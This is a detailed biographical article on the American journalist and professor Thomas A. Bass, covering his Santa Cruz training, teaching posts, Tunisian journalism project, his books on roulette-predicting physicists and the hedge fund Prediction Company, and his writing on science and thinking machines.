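# Thomas A. Bass, journalist, author and professor of English and journalism

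## Education, teaching posts and magazine work, 1973 to 2026

Thomas A. Bass (born 1951) is an American nonfiction writer who teaches English and journalism as a professor at the University at Albany, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). He is best known for *The Eudaemonic Pie* (1985), about a group of physicists in Santa Cruz, California, who built concealed computers to predict roulette, and its sequel *The Predictors* (1999), which follows the same physicists into the financial markets. His six other books cover science in Africa, the work of leading scientists, the Vietnam War and its aftermath, censorship in Vietnam, and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. He has also written for magazines and newspapers for fifty years and taught for much of that time.

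### Chicago and Santa Cruz

Bass trained in literature and history. His 2026 curriculum vitae, *Thomas A. Bass*, lists an A.B. with honors in the humanities from the University of Chicago (1973) and a Ph.D. from the University of California, Santa Cruz (1980). A blurb for *The Predictors*, preserved on the bookseller uculture.fr's page *Biographie de Thomas Bass*, credits him with "advanced degrees" from both universities, but the Chicago degree is a bachelor's.

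His doctorate is in History of Consciousness, an interdisciplinary programme that Santa Cruz still runs. Simpson (2013), in *Guide to the History of Consciousness Board records*, traces it to 1966, when a small group of professors, including the historian Page Smith and the philosopher Maurice Natanson, took a proposal directly to the University of California's Graduate Council. Dean McHenry, the campus's founding chancellor, said they never consulted him. For more than a decade the programme had no professors of its own, so members of other "boards of studies", as Santa Cruz then called its departments, did all the teaching. This caused budget and continuity problems, and graduates of such an unusual programme struggled to find teaching jobs.

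Students in those years largely directed themselves. The classicist Norman O. Brown, who taught in the programme from its early years, described its aim in 1970 as "not the transmission of the known, but the discussion of the unknown". Hayden White, the historian who took over the programme in July 1978, recalled in a set of interviews, White and Vanderscoff (2013), *Hayden White*, that the students were bright and had come because they did not want seminars in methodology. They wanted to work out their own philosophies of life and do experimental work. Some argued that they should be able to make a film or write a play instead of a dissertation, and White had to explain that a dissertation "has to be written".

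White hired full-time faculty, beginning with James Clifford, a historian of anthropology, and soon afterwards Donna Haraway, a historian of biology. He told outsiders that the programme studied the history of the human sciences, since that was what its professors had in common, but he admitted to his interviewer that this was a pitch. In practice the course of study depended on individuals, and the programme turned away applicants whose interests matched nobody's on the faculty. White had been brought in to rebuild the programme and was speaking more than thirty years later, so he may slightly exaggerate how bad its condition was when he arrived, but Simpson's history also describes the lack of faculty and the instability.

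Most of Bass's training fell in the programme's loose early period. He lists a Ford Foundation grant for graduate study from 1974 to 1977 and University of California Regents Fellowships from 1977 to 1979, which suggests that he started about four years before White arrived. Simpson catalogues a 1972–76 file on a three-year Ford Foundation grant among the programme's papers. Bass's grant may have come from that money, though no document connects the two. He spent 1978–79, White's first academic year, as a correspondent in Europe.

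The title of Bass's dissertation, "Fiction and History", is close to the subject of White's best-known work, which is about how historians construct the past by writing about it. But Bass names no supervisor in his CV, and he had been a graduate student for several years before White arrived, so any influence is a guess.

### First reporting

Bass was a journalist before he earned his PhD, and his early articles were not science reporting. In July 1976 *Mother Jones*, a left-leaning magazine in San Francisco, published his "Moving Gary, Indiana to the Great Plains", and that year he also won an award from the Fund for Investigative Journalism. *Paris Metro* published his "Les Halles Dossier" in 1979, and in 1981 he wrote for the *Santa Cruz Weekly* on why there was a bank on every corner.

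Bass began writing about science in 1982, while also publishing literary work. *Smithsonian* ran his article on high-altitude biology in Gothic, Colorado, that May. In the summer the literary quarterly *Antioch Review* published "An Encounter with Robert Coover", on the experimental American novelist. By November he had also published "Acid Rain in the Rockies" in the nature and conservation magazine *Audubon*. In 1983 he wrote about seeds for *Audubon* and about genetics for *Omni*, a popular science magazine. That October he published "Gravity's Rainbow as Orphic Text" in *Pynchon Notes*, a journal for scholars of the novelist Thomas Pynchon.

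In 1984 the *Journal of Mammalogy* published "Effects of Moonlight on Microhabitat Use by Desert Rodents", which Bass wrote with M. V. Price and N. M. Waser. Within a year or so of that paper, he also published on Orphic myth in Pynchon. Literary criticism then becomes rare in the selection of articles in his CV, though it returns in 2021 with essays on the writers Nguyen Huy Thiep and Viet Thanh Nguyen. His science reporting continues for decades.

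He gives no reason there for the change, but a few circumstances may help explain it. He had no teaching post between 1980 and 1985, and graduates of his programme were having trouble getting one. In 1982 he earned a certificate from New York University's graduate school of business, which suggests he was considering other kinds of work. He also had a scientific story nearby, since the roulette physicists were in Santa Cruz too, and the blurb at uculture.fr describes him as a member of their group. The poor academic job market cannot be the whole explanation, because he was already reporting in 1976, when he had a lectureship and a grant. His training was not an obstacle either. UC Santa Cruz's *History of Consciousness*, the programme's current catalogue entry, describes a focus "on problems rather than disciplines", so its students were less tied to a single field.

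### Teaching posts

Bass gives the following posts in his CV.

| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978, 1979–1980 | University of California, Santa Cruz | Lecturer in Literature and History |
| 1985–1987, 1990, 1993, 1998, 2000 | Hamilton College | Visiting Assistant Professor of Comparative Literature |
| 1989–1999, 2010 onwards | Hamilton College | Scholar-in-Residence |
| 2001–2004 | Hamilton College | Visiting Professor of Comparative Literature and American Studies |
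| 2003 | Hamilton College in New York City Program | Director, "Media in the Digital Age" |
| 2005 onwards | University at Albany | Professor of English and Journalism |
| 2011 | Institut d'Etudes Politiques (Sciences Po), Paris | Visiting Professor |
| 2014 | Institut de Presse et des Sciences de l'Information, Tunis | Visiting Professor |

Bass's academic base for some twenty years was Hamilton, a small liberal arts college in upstate New York, though he never held a permanent professorship there. His visiting appointments, which lasted a year or two, fell almost exactly between his periods as a European correspondent for *Smithsonian*, *Audubon*, Pacific News Service and others in 1983–85, 1987–88, 1991–92, 1996–97 and 2000–01.

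Bass took a post at the University at Albany in 2005, when he was 54. His faculty page, *Thomas Bass*, lists him in both the English and Communication departments and as director of the Journalism Honors Program. This was the first time his academic title had included journalism; his earlier posts had all been in literature, history or American studies. His year at Sciences Po coincided with a sabbatical from Albany.

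In 2015 Bass became a founding board member of Albany's Museum of Political Corruption, and he edited and published *William Kennedy: On Journalism*, about the Albany novelist and former newspaperman. He chaired the jury of the Nellie Bly Award for Investigative Reporting from 2017 to 2020, and in May 2019 he organised a conference on ethics in New York State with the *Albany Times Union*, the city's daily newspaper.

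### The Tunisian investigative reporting project

The largest grants of his career paid for journalism training in Tunisia, where an uprising had driven out President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011 and weakened state control of the press. Bass was principal investigator on two of them. The US State Department gave $250,000 for a partnership between American and Tunisian universities, which SUNY dates from November 2012 to September 2015. The National Endowment for Democracy, a private foundation funded mainly by Congress, gave $60,000 for "Strengthening Investigative Journalism", which SUNY dates from February 2016 to August 2017. A colleague, R. Armao, was co-investigator on both.

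The partner was the Institut de Presse et des Sciences de l'Information, the journalism school in Tunis where Bass was visiting professor in 2014. According to the University at Albany, he led workshops on investigative reporting and helped to develop a graduate programme in journalism. In April 2014 the school held a three-day international colloquium on investigative reporting with the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, and Bass gave the opening address. The day after the colloquium ended, *La Presse*, a Tunis newspaper, ran a piece under his name with a French headline that translates as "Your country needs start-up journalism".

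Beyond that, the results are hard to judge. Bass, SUNY and the university don't say how many reporters were trained or name any investigation that came out of the workshops. The university still describes the graduate programme as under development, although the second grant ended in 2017, and does not report that any students enrolled. The results that can be counted are Bass's own articles from the period, one in *The Atlantic* in June 2013 on Tunisia as a battleground for Salafists, adherents of a strict form of Sunni Islam, and "Her Scoop Saved Tunisia" in *The Daily Beast* in April 2014. The project also seems to have led to more work like it. In May 2016 he ran a workshop in Amman on how to cover closed political organisations for Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, a regional training network, and went on a State Department lecture tour to Bamako, in Mali.

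### Entrepreneurial journalism, 2016

In January 2016 Bass attended the Scripps Howard Journalism Entrepreneurship Institute at Arizona State University, which teaches professors how to include the business of starting news ventures in their courses. As a result, the University at Albany offered a new class that spring, "Entrepreneurial Journalism". In the university's press release, *Students Get a Look at 'Reinventing the News Business'* (2016), Bass said that newspapers were closing, that "traditional models for researching and reporting news are up for grabs", and that he could think of nothing more important to teach journalism majors. He made these remarks before leaving for Arizona, and they describe hopes for the course. The university did not say how many students took it or whether any of them went on to start a publication.

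### Outlets and awards

Short biographies of Bass tend to name *The New Yorker* first. *Biography*, on his own website, calls him "a frequent contributor" to the magazine. Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists and writers, uses the same phrase on its page *Thomas A. Bass*. The University at Albany wrote in 2016 that his work appeared in the magazine "regularly".

His CV does not support this. Among his selected articles, Bass lists two for *The New Yorker*: "Black Box" (1999), which is tied to his book *The Predictors*, and "The Spy Who Loved Us" (2005), which became his 2009 book of that name. A third piece could be missing, but he is unlikely to have left out a *New Yorker* article while including a debate on fracking in the *Utica Observer-Dispatch* and an article in *Sky Magazine*. More recent biographies are more accurate. *Thomas A. Bass*, from OR Books, which published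 his Fukushima book, and *Thomas Bass*, from the Pulitzer Center, both call him simply "a contributor".

He wrote more often for other magazines. The same list has thirteen pieces for *Omni* between 1983 and 1996, nine for *Wired* between 1995 and 1999, and six for *Smithsonian* between 1982 and 1990. From 2017 to 2022 he wrote most often for the *Mekong Review*, a literary magazine about Asia, which published ten of his articles and a reprint. He has written four long pieces for *The American Scholar* since 2020. The list also has four pieces each for *Discover*, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. About half of the pieces for the two newspapers, or somewhat more, are book reviews.

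Two other distinctions are slightly more modest than the biographies suggest. The *Biography* lists his "books", in the plural, among *The New York Times*'s notable books of the year, but Bass records that distinction in his CV only for *The Eudaemonic Pie*. The Overseas Press Club citation that several biographies mention was a 2006 honorable mention for the Cunningham Award for foreign reporting.

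Most of his other honours are grants that pay for a writer's time or travel. He held artist's fellowships from the New York Foundation for the Arts in 1991 and 2020 (the second worth 7,000 dollars) and from the Blue Mountain Center in 1994. The Fund for Investigative Journalism supported him in 1976 and 2006. The Ethics and Excellence in Journalism Foundation gave him awards in 2007 and 2009, and the Robert B. Silvers Foundation gave him 2,500 dollars for work in progress in 2020. In 2026 he received 7,500 dollars from the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds reporting and has no role in the Pulitzer Prizes.

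As of late 2026, Bass is still Professor of English and Journalism at the University at Albany. The university's *English Faculty* lists him among the serving professors, separately from the emeriti, and the university used his full title that spring in its news of his reporting on Fukushima, fifteen years after the disaster.

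## The Eudaemonic Pie (1985) and The Predictors (1999), his books on prediction

Bass was a student and lecturer at Santa Cruz for most of the 1970s, when a group of physicists there set out to beat roulette with hidden computers. Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard, graduate students who had grown up together in Silver City, New Mexico, led the group. They called it Eudaemonic Enterprises, after Aristotle's word for the happiness of an active, rational life, and its members became known as the Eudaemons.

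Bass took part in the project, though it is unclear how much. The author's note in a bookseller's listing, Schweitzer's *The Eudaemonic Pie*, calls him "a member of the group", and Serious Poker's review, *The Eudaemonic Pie* (1997), counts him among the hackers in the story. Neither describes what he did. Bass's book opens with two members walking into a casino with computers in the soles of their shoes. But the group first tested its computers in Las Vegas in 1978, and Bass spent 1978–79 as a correspondent in Europe, so he probably had to reconstruct some of the early trips from what the others told him.

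### How the computer predicted the ball

A croupier spins the wheel one way and rolls the ball the other way around a sloping track above it. Casinos traditionally keep taking bets for a while after that, so a player can time the ball and the wheel before betting. Friction slows the ball until it can no longer stay on the outer rim. On a level wheel, it leaves the rim at the same speed every time, however hard the croupier threw it. It then slides down the slope, hits one of several metal deflectors and drops onto the wheel, where it bounces between the pockets until it stops.

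The calculation is fairly simple, as Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, showed. The ball leaves the rim when its angular speed falls to a critical value, ω_c = √((g/r) tan α), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, r is the radius of the track and α is its slope. If the ball is moving at speed ω when the player measures it, and slows at a constant rate d, it will leave the rim after a time

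t = (ω − ω_c) / d.

The slide from the rim to the deflectors takes about the same time on every spin, so the player can add it as a constant. The computer then works out how far the ball and the wheel will each have turned when the ball hits a deflector, and the difference between their positions gives the part of the wheel that will be under the ball. Small and Tse did not try to calculate the bouncing after that. A gambler has to learn from experience how far the ball usually travels on a particular wheel.

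The Eudaemons eventually divided the work between two people. The first, the data taker, watched the wheel and pressed a switch with a toe as the ball and the wheel passed a fixed point. Two passes of the ball gave its speed, and a third showed how quickly it was slowing. According to Snow and DeVaul, in *1978 Eudaemonic Enterprises*, the computer had a 6502 microprocessor and 5K of memory, and sent its prediction by radio to the second player, the bettor. The bettor felt the signal as taps from a device in the shoe and put chips on the indicated numbers, so the person staring at the wheel was not the one winning money.

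The program also allowed for the wheel's tilt and the ball's bounce and scatter, according to a summary of the book, What I Just Read's *The Eudaemonic Pie by Thomas A. Bass* (2023). A tilted wheel helps the player because the ball tends to leave the rim on one side. The mathematician Edward Thorp found that about a third of the Las Vegas wheels he studied were tilted enough to exploit.

### The odds and the winnings

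An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, and a winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1. A player who bets $1 on a number wins once in 38 spins on average and then gets back $36, including the stake. The average return is therefore 36/38, or about 94.7 cents per dollar. The casino keeps the other 5.3% on average, a share called the house edge, which *The Practical Scope of the Central Limit Theorem* (2021) gives as 2/38.

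According to the book, the Eudaemons had a 44% advantage. To gain 44 cents on each dollar bet, a player must win the $36 once in 25 spins (1.44/36 = 0.04). The computer therefore only had to raise the chance of a hit from one in 38 to one in 25, which did not require it to be very accurate. If the bettor covered five neighbouring numbers, the ball would have to land among them 20% of the time, compared with 13% by luck.

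Even with odds this good, a player can lose for a long time. Someone who bet on one number for 100 spins, with a 4% chance of winning each time, would have a 23% chance of finishing behind. Spreading the money over five numbers would reduce that chance to about 5%. Bass discusses this problem at length in the book, and it helps explain why the group, which had little money, bet so cautiously.

The figure of 44% may not be the Eudaemons' own measurement, because Thorp had reported the same number for an earlier device. He had the idea in 1955 and built the device at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1960–61 with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Thorp (1998) reports in *The Invention of the First Wearable Computer* that the device, an analog computer the size of a cigarette pack, gave an expected gain of 44% on the most favoured eighth of the wheel in the laboratory.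 He and Shannon took it to Las Vegas with their wives in the summer of 1961. Shannon timed the wheel, and Thorp or Betty Shannon listened for musical tones in an earpiece and placed the bets. The predictions were as good as in the laboratory, but a minor hardware problem kept them from betting seriously.

Thorp's published account partly inspired the Eudaemons, but Small and Tse disagree with Bass about how much it helped them technically. They point out that Thorp's 1969 paper describes roulette without equations, and that copying the device from it would have taken considerable skill. The Eudaemons' advance was to use a cheap digital microprocessor small enough to fit in a shoe, though Bass describes an earlier project that took a digital computer to a roulette table in 1972.

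The Eudaemons never won much. Some of their average bets were as low as 60 cents. With a 44% advantage, a bet of that size earns about 26 cents, so making $1,000 would take nearly 3,800 bets. They cleared $1,000 on one good day, and later realised that they should have raised their stakes much earlier. By then the hardware was the main problem. They spent more than a year on the shoe version, which worked briefly before electrical noise produced false signals. *What I Just Read* quotes one member, who consoled himself that they already had their "statistical victory". That claim is more modest than the publicity for *The Predictors*, in which Walter Wriston, a former head of Citibank, wrote of a shoe computer "that beat the roulette wheel in Las Vegas".

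Small and Tse's experiments support the method, but not an advantage as large as 44%. They first timed a casino-grade European wheel by hand, much as the Eudaemons had, and predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins. That is an expected return of 18%, but luck alone would give about 11 correct predictions, so the result is weak evidence. They then ran 700 trials with a camera above the wheel. The ball landed in the predicted pocket significantly more often than expected by chance, but for 30 of the 37 pockets the results were within the normal range of luck. They concluded that the margin for profit was "quite slim". Their wheel was level, though, and the Eudaemons may have done better on tilted ones.

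Some reviewers were disappointed that the story ends without a big win. In *The eudaemonic pie* (1985), a review in the magazine *Creative Computing*, Lockwood gave the book a C, called the ending "downright disappointing" and complained of too many tangents. The reviewer at Serious Poker mostly enjoyed it but could have done without some of the shopping trips. The newspapers were warmer, at least in the excerpts Bass chose for *The Eudaemonic Pie*, his web page on the book. Christopher Lehmann-Haupt of *The New York Times* compared it to a piñata because so much falls out of it, from useless roulette systems to chaos theory. He seems to have liked the same digressions that annoyed Lockwood. Thorp praised the book too, and suggested that the friendships may have been the greater reward.

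### Did the book cause Nevada's ban?

Houghton Mifflin published *The Eudaemonic Pie* in April 1985. On 9 May Nevada senators introduced Senate Bill 467, and on 1 July it became a crime to use any device in a casino to project the outcome of a game, keep track of cards or work out odds and strategy. The penalty for a first offence was one to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The legal writer I. Nelson Rose soon suggested that the book and the law were connected, and others repeated the idea.

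The legislative record points to blackjack instead. The original bill covered only devices for games "played with cards", so it would have left roulette computers legal. This is the main reason Schnell-Davis, in *High-Tech Casino Advantage Play*, judges the claim about the book "likely incorrect". A spokesman for the casino company Harrah's told senators about card-counting computers that players strapped to their bodies and that anyone could buy in California for about $3,000. A staff member of the state's Gaming Control Board testified that two rural casinos had lost $160,000 and $85,000. The newspaper report on the final vote, *Blackjack Devices to Count Cards Barred by Nevada Assembly* (1985), also describes the bill only as a measure against card-counting computers.

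Casinos had known about these machines for years. The engineer Keith Taft tested his first blackjack computer in Las Vegas in 1972, and in 1977 casinos at Lake Tahoe caught a team using his devices. The FBI took five months to conclude that they were computers and not cheating devices, so the players went free. New Jersey's casino regulator banned electronic aids at table games in 1983, two years before Bass's book.

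The book could still have had a small effect. The day after the bill was introduced, the senate removed the words about cards, which extended the ban to roulette. Schnell-Davis gives no reason for the amendment, and a senator or lobbyist may have heard of the Eudaemons by then. But the casinos already had a reason to want the law, and it would very probably have passed without the book. Nevada amended the law in 2011 and 2013, and the current text still covers any device that "projects the outcome of the game".

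### From roulette to markets

Farmer and Packard became leading researchers in chaos theory, the study of systems that follow fixed rules but become unpredictable over time because small differences at the start grow quickly. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had used a kind of roulette wheel to explain this sensitivity decades earlier. Short-term prediction is often still possible because the differences take time to grow. In the 1980s Farmer, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Packard, at the University of Illinois, found they could use chaos to improve short-term forecasts of fluid flows. Farmer recalled in Bloomberg's *Millennium Shuts Down Pioneering Quant Hedge Fund* that they thought "maybe we could predict markets too". In 1991 they founded Prediction Company in Santa Fe, New Mexico, with James McGill, who had already started several technology companies.

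Markets are a harder problem than roulette because nobody knows the equations. The physicists looked for patterns in what they called state space, a graph with one axis for each quantity that describes a system. In *Chaos Hits Wall Street*, Farmer explained the idea to Berreby using a pendulum. If one axis is the pendulum's position and the other its velocity, friction makes the plotted line spiral in towards the centre. A computer can extend the spiral to predict the next swing without using the laws of physics. Prediction Company did the same with prices, using hundreds of axes instead of two. It usually found nothing useful, but occasionally a few variables were enough to predict what would happen next. Packard called these cases pockets of predictability. The firm did not need many of them, since Farmer thought that being right 55% of the time would make them rich.

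Economists' two main objections were that a computer searching so many variables will always find some accidental patterns, and that the physicists did not much care what caused the patterns they found. Farmer agreed that it was "very easy to hallucinate on financial data". To guard against this, the staff would build a model on older prices, keep the data from, say, 1982 onwards locked away, and test the model on them only when everyone agreed it was ready.

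The economist John Geanakoplos also argued that real patterns would not last. If everyone knew that prices would rise on Tuesday, they would buy on Monday night and the rise would come early. The firm could delay this by keeping its methods secret, but it could not stop others from finding the same patterns.

The founders also had to give up some of the Santa Cruz spirit. Farmer and Packard had wanted to run the firm as a collective, but McGill talked them out of it. Parunak relates in *The Predictors* that investors then insisted the two "bankable partners" receive more equity than their junior colleagues. After a long search, the founders made a deal with O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago derivatives firm, one day before Swiss Bank Corporation took over O'Connor. Swiss Bank later merged into UBS, which became Prediction Company's only client.

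### What Bass could show of the results

Bass wrote about this world for magazines before the book came out. "High Phynance on Wall Street" (*Wired*, January 1997) profiles David Shaw, a very successful mathematical trader who also appears in *The Predictors*. "Black Box" (*The New Yorker*, spring 1999) is about a computer on a trading floor whose program is a mystery to the people around it. In the excerpt on the *Publications* page of Bass's website, a trader admits that he finds the computer "a little threatening".

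In the American subtitle of *The Predictors*, the physicists "Used Chaos Theory to Trade Their Way to a Fortune". In the British one they only set out to beat Wall Street, which fits the evidence in the book better. Kirkus Reviews, in a mostly favourable review that objects to the amount of Santa Fe local colour, notes that the founders profited from their corporate backing before their programs were proven. Chaos theory was also only part of the firm's method, which included ordinary linear models, neural networks and other tools. Parunak praises Bass's account of why the firm needed several.

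The most serious criticism came from Leonard Smith, a statistician at the London School of Economics. In *Feeding frenzy is short of juice* (Times Higher Education, 2000), he called the book entertaining and clearly explained, but complained that it had "virtually no numbers", even for 1996. He also asked why all the junior partners had left. He thought their departure ended the Eudaemonic ideal of scientists sharing the profits, and that Bass had left out the conflict. Smith thought the roulette book was better because Bass had no conflict of interest when he wrote it.

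Parunak, however, found "brutal honesty" in the account of how scientists became businesspeople. The two reviews are partly compatible, since Bass can be frank about negotiations with banks and still avoid writing about quarrels among the founders. Smith is more convincing on the returns, because a reader in 1999 could not have checked whether the models worked, and Bass had belonged to the roulette group that Farmer and Packard led. But Smith's suspicion of a conflict of interest also applies to the first book, since Bass took part in the events it describes.

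Later reporting suggests that the models worked. The firm made only a small profit on futures at first, but it did well as soon as it began trading shares in 1996. It had one losing year, 2007, and managed about $4 billion at its peak, according to Bloomberg. Its Sharpe ratio, which compares a fund's returns with how much they fluctuate, was 3, which is very high. Some of this comes from Farmer's recollections, and there are no published accounts to check it against.

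The Irish Times' *The Predictors*, a favourable review of the book, reports UBS's purchase of a quarter of the firm in March 2000. UBS later bought the rest, when the company had 46 staff, according to Finextra's *UBS buys out Prediction Company*. After the financial crisis, new limits on banks' trading led UBS to sell it to the hedge fund Millennium Management in 2013. Millennium closed it in 2018, when it was still profitable but managed less than $350 million. By then hundreds of rivals were trying to profit from the same small differences between related share prices. Such profits had shrunk, as Geanakoplos predicted, but slowly enough for the founders to do well.

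### Later judgements and the documentary

Bass seems to have become more critical of finance after *The Predictors*. The *Irish Times* reviewer thought he came away with "an apparent enthusiasm" for it, although a *New York Times* excerpt on his web page for the book praises his account of how derivatives "turned world finance into a casino". In May 2009, after the financial crisis, he published "Derivatives: The Crystal Meth of Finance" in the *Huffington Post*, which was reprinted in a McGraw-Hill collection of opposing views on business ethics. He has also consulted for Citadel Investment Group on financial forecasting and patent litigation.

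He returned to the subject of gambling in March 2016, when he reviewed *The Perfect Bet*, Adam Kucharski's book on scientific betting, for *The Wall Street Journal*. The headline, which an editor may have written, was "Humanity Hasn't Got a Chance". It suggests that he thought machines had won the contest with humans that the Eudaemons helped to start.

Britain's Channel 4 made a 90-minute documentary, *The Predictors*, in 2003, with Bass as a presenter or consultant. Focus Features and Trademark Films took up the dramatic rights to both books, but no feature film seems to have followed. Danish Documentary Productions bought the documentary rights to *The Eudaemonic Pie* in 2019, and Netflix took an option on both books in 2022. Bass dates the start of filming, with Danish Documentary and the American company Motto Pictures, to 2022 in one entry of his CV and 2023 in another. OR Books describes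 the film on its author page for Bass as still being made, and there is no sign of a release as of late 2026.

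## Writing on science, computing and thinking machines, 1985 to 2020

In the year *The Eudaemonic Pie* came out, Bass began work on a book about science in Africa, where he had travelled widely as a teenager. He accompanied seven scientific expeditions there from 1985 to 1987 and described them in *Camping with the Prince and Other Tales of Science in Africa* (1990).

### Science in Africa

In the book, Bass tries to see Africa's problems from African points of view, and he finds the continent more complicated and resilient than outsiders generally assume. He writes about African scientists including Thomas Odhiambo, a Kenyan entomologist who founded an insect research centre in Nairobi, and Oyewale Tomori, a Nigerian virologist.

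Bass also sold articles on the same subjects. In his CV he lists at least six on Africa between 1985 and 1988, including one for *Audubon* on the Niger flood and two for *Smithsonian*, on the fishes of Lake Malawi and the continent's fight against insects. "Why the Green Revolution Failed in Africa" (*The Geographical Magazine*, 1988) is about the high-yield crops and fertilisers that had raised harvests in Asia.

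His later titles make a bolder claim about whose knowledge counts as science. In 1992 he wrote about witch doctors and psychiatry for *Omni*, and then wrote "Science in Traditional African Culture" for an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* yearbook. One can fairly easily argue that a Kenyan entomologist may understand Kenyan pests better than a visiting expert does, but calling traditional practice science is harder to defend because someone has to show that the practice works.

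*The Christian Science Monitor* liked the mixture in *Camping with the Prince*, which it described as "one part science, one part travel, two parts bemused, yet impassioned observation". A British edition came out in 1992 and a revised American edition in 1997.

### Conversations with scientists

Bass's next book, *Reinventing the Future* (1994), collects conversations with leading scientists. On his website, Bass calls them "iconoclasts, rebels, and Nobel prize winners" and says the conversations share the subject of science as the dominant metaphor of the twentieth century. Newspapers in London and Toronto ran extracts, and Japanese and Chinese editions followed.

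The book probably grew out of his work for *Omni*. Between 1988 and 1993 he wrote for the magazine about Luc Montagnier and the discovery of the AIDS virus, and about selfish genes, new drugs, the abortion pill, chaos theory and brain cells. A year after the book came out, he began doing interviews for *Wired*, the San Francisco technology magazine, where his subjects were more often inventors and businessmen.

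### Negroponte and the Media Lab

Bass's *Being Nicholas* (*Wired*, November 1995) profiles Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Negroponte was also an investor in *Wired* and one of its columnists, so the magazine was not a neutral place to profile him. Bass mentions both roles and asks about them.

Bass opens with Negroponte keeping a delegation from Singapore waiting while he spends 45 minutes on the design of a metal lunchbox for the lab's tenth birthday party. Negroponte had asked for one that cost $8, but the prototype cost $45. He then gives Bass a second tour of the building, this time behind the scenes. They cross a ceiling made of chicken wire and look down on hundreds of last year's best computers, which the lab is throwing out. Bass briefly imagines backing a truck up to the door to take them. They also pass a $2 million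 parallel computer that is only five years old but has already been overtaken by desktop machines.

Bass clearly enjoyed the lab. Negroponte, who had trained as an architect, modelled it partly on the Bauhaus, the German school of art and design, so photographers, film-makers and typographers worked there beside the engineers. But Bass often asked about money, including whether Negroponte had felt any conflict of interest in taking military funds just after the Vietnam War (Negroponte had been proud to get them) and whether corporate sponsors might start to set the lab's agenda.

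Negroponte replied that a typical sponsor paid $250,000 a year and got access to $25 million of research. With 105 sponsors, each paid for about 1% of the work, so no single company could easily dictate to the lab, though they had more influence as a group. Negroponte admitted in the same interview that publishers had helped pay for the building and that the lab then left them "in the dust" once technology companies were allowed to contribute.

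Bass also asked about privacy, which Negroponte called the dark side of the internet. Negroponte had compared computers to butlers and chauffeurs in his book *Being Digital*, and Bass asked what would happen if they became masters instead. Negroponte said that people already delegate to those who know more, as passengers do to a pilot. The comparison is weak because a pilot is also on the plane and wants to land safely, but Bass did not point this out. Negroponte expected machines to become smarter than people but did not believe in artificial consciousness.

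### Other work for *Wired*

Three months earlier, in "Gene Genie", Bass had written about Leonard Adleman, who had used DNA as a computer. According to Stanford University's short history of the field, Adleman encoded a route-finding problem in the four bases of DNA in 1994. The strands joined up in a test tube to form a great many possible routes at once, and he used chemistry to pick out the right one. The summary on Bass's website credits the DNA computer with a hundred times the speed of the best conventional supercomputer and a billion times its energy efficiency.

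Three Oxford scientists had already objected in *Science* in April 1995 that solving larger problems with DNA would need unrealistic numbers of molecules, according to 21stC, a Columbia University magazine. A traveller can visit ten cities in 3.6 million different orders and twenty cities in about 2.4 billion billion. A DNA computer that tries every order needs at least one molecule for each, so its speed does not help much.

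In October 1996 Bass interviewed Walter Wriston, the former head of Citibank, about the future of money. The introduction compares Wriston to a cypherpunk, one of the activists who wanted to use encryption to keep governments out of people's private affairs.

Bass wrote about wearable computers in 1998, about twenty years after the Eudaemons hid them in their shoes. He expected people would soon wear them all the time, and the summary of the piece ends with a joke about the Borg, the half-machine species in *Star Trek* whose members share one mind. In 2012 he presented a television item on the subject from the MIT Museum. His last listed article for *Wired*, in December 1999, is about Interval Research, a laboratory funded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Allen had just told its staff that he wanted less research and more development. Bass had asked Negroponte about this kind of pressure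 from funders.

### The 2015 essay on thinking machines

Much of what Bass has written about technology since then is very short. The literary agent John Brockman asked scientists and writers a question every year on his website Edge, and Bass answered at least eight times between 2001 and 2018. In Edge's *What Is the Last Question?* (2018), Brockman traces the idea to the artist James Lee Byars, who phoned famous people live on Belgian television in 1968 and asked each for a question.

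The question for 2015 was what people thought about machines that think. Bass (2015) answered in the three-paragraph *Thinking About Thinking Machines*. He begins by ranking thinking below understanding, and understanding below creating. He writes that machines already think, but about dull or harmful things: landing aeroplanes, selling him stuff, surveillance and censorship. He had just published an account of his own dealings with Vietnamese censors.

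Bass says thinking machines have been adolescent for sixty years, and he wants them to "grow up" and acquire more poetry and humour. He thinks this should be the art project of the century, funded by governments, foundations, universities and businesses. He argues that everyone would gain, because people have lately made many bad decisions, sometimes because they had poor information, sometimes because they had too much, and sometimes because they could not understand what they had. He calls for less surveillance and selling, and for "more artist-programmers and artistic programming".

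Bass also makes fun of a report that a computer posing as a thirteen-year-old boy had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The program was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that played a Ukrainian teenager at an event run by the University of Reading in June 2014. It convinced a third of the judges in five-minute chats, partly because they made allowances for a foreign child.

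Machines have since done much better. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time and had to identify the human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time. On the researchers' instructions, it was still pretending to be young, playing a shy person who used slang. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that ordinary readers could not reliably tell a chatbot's poems from those of famous poets and, on average, preferred the chatbot's. Casual readers' preferences do not settle whether the poems are any good.

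Bass's complaint in the essay is about what people use machines for. He does not discuss catastrophe, loss of control or the goals machines might develop, although he had raised loss of control with Negroponte twenty years earlier. The Marginalian's *What to Think About Machines That Think*, a review of the book of answers, quotes another contributor, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who warned of "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". The computer scientist Danny Hillis, also a contributor, expected thinking machines to be ambitious and hungry for power, and pointed out that companies and governments already drift away from the aims of the people who designed them.

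His remedy has a problem he had described three years earlier. A machine with charm and a sense of humour could be very good at selling things and at keeping people in front of a screen.

### Screens, lenses and meaning

Bass gave that earlier warning in 2012, when Edge asked for a favourite explanation. His answer, *We Are Enslaved Not By What We Fear* (Bass, 2012), compared two novels about social control. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the state watches people through screens they fear. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, pleasures people want, such as drugs, games and pornography, keep them obedient. Bass thought Huxley's model was the one to worry about, since people now enjoy the screens used to watch them.

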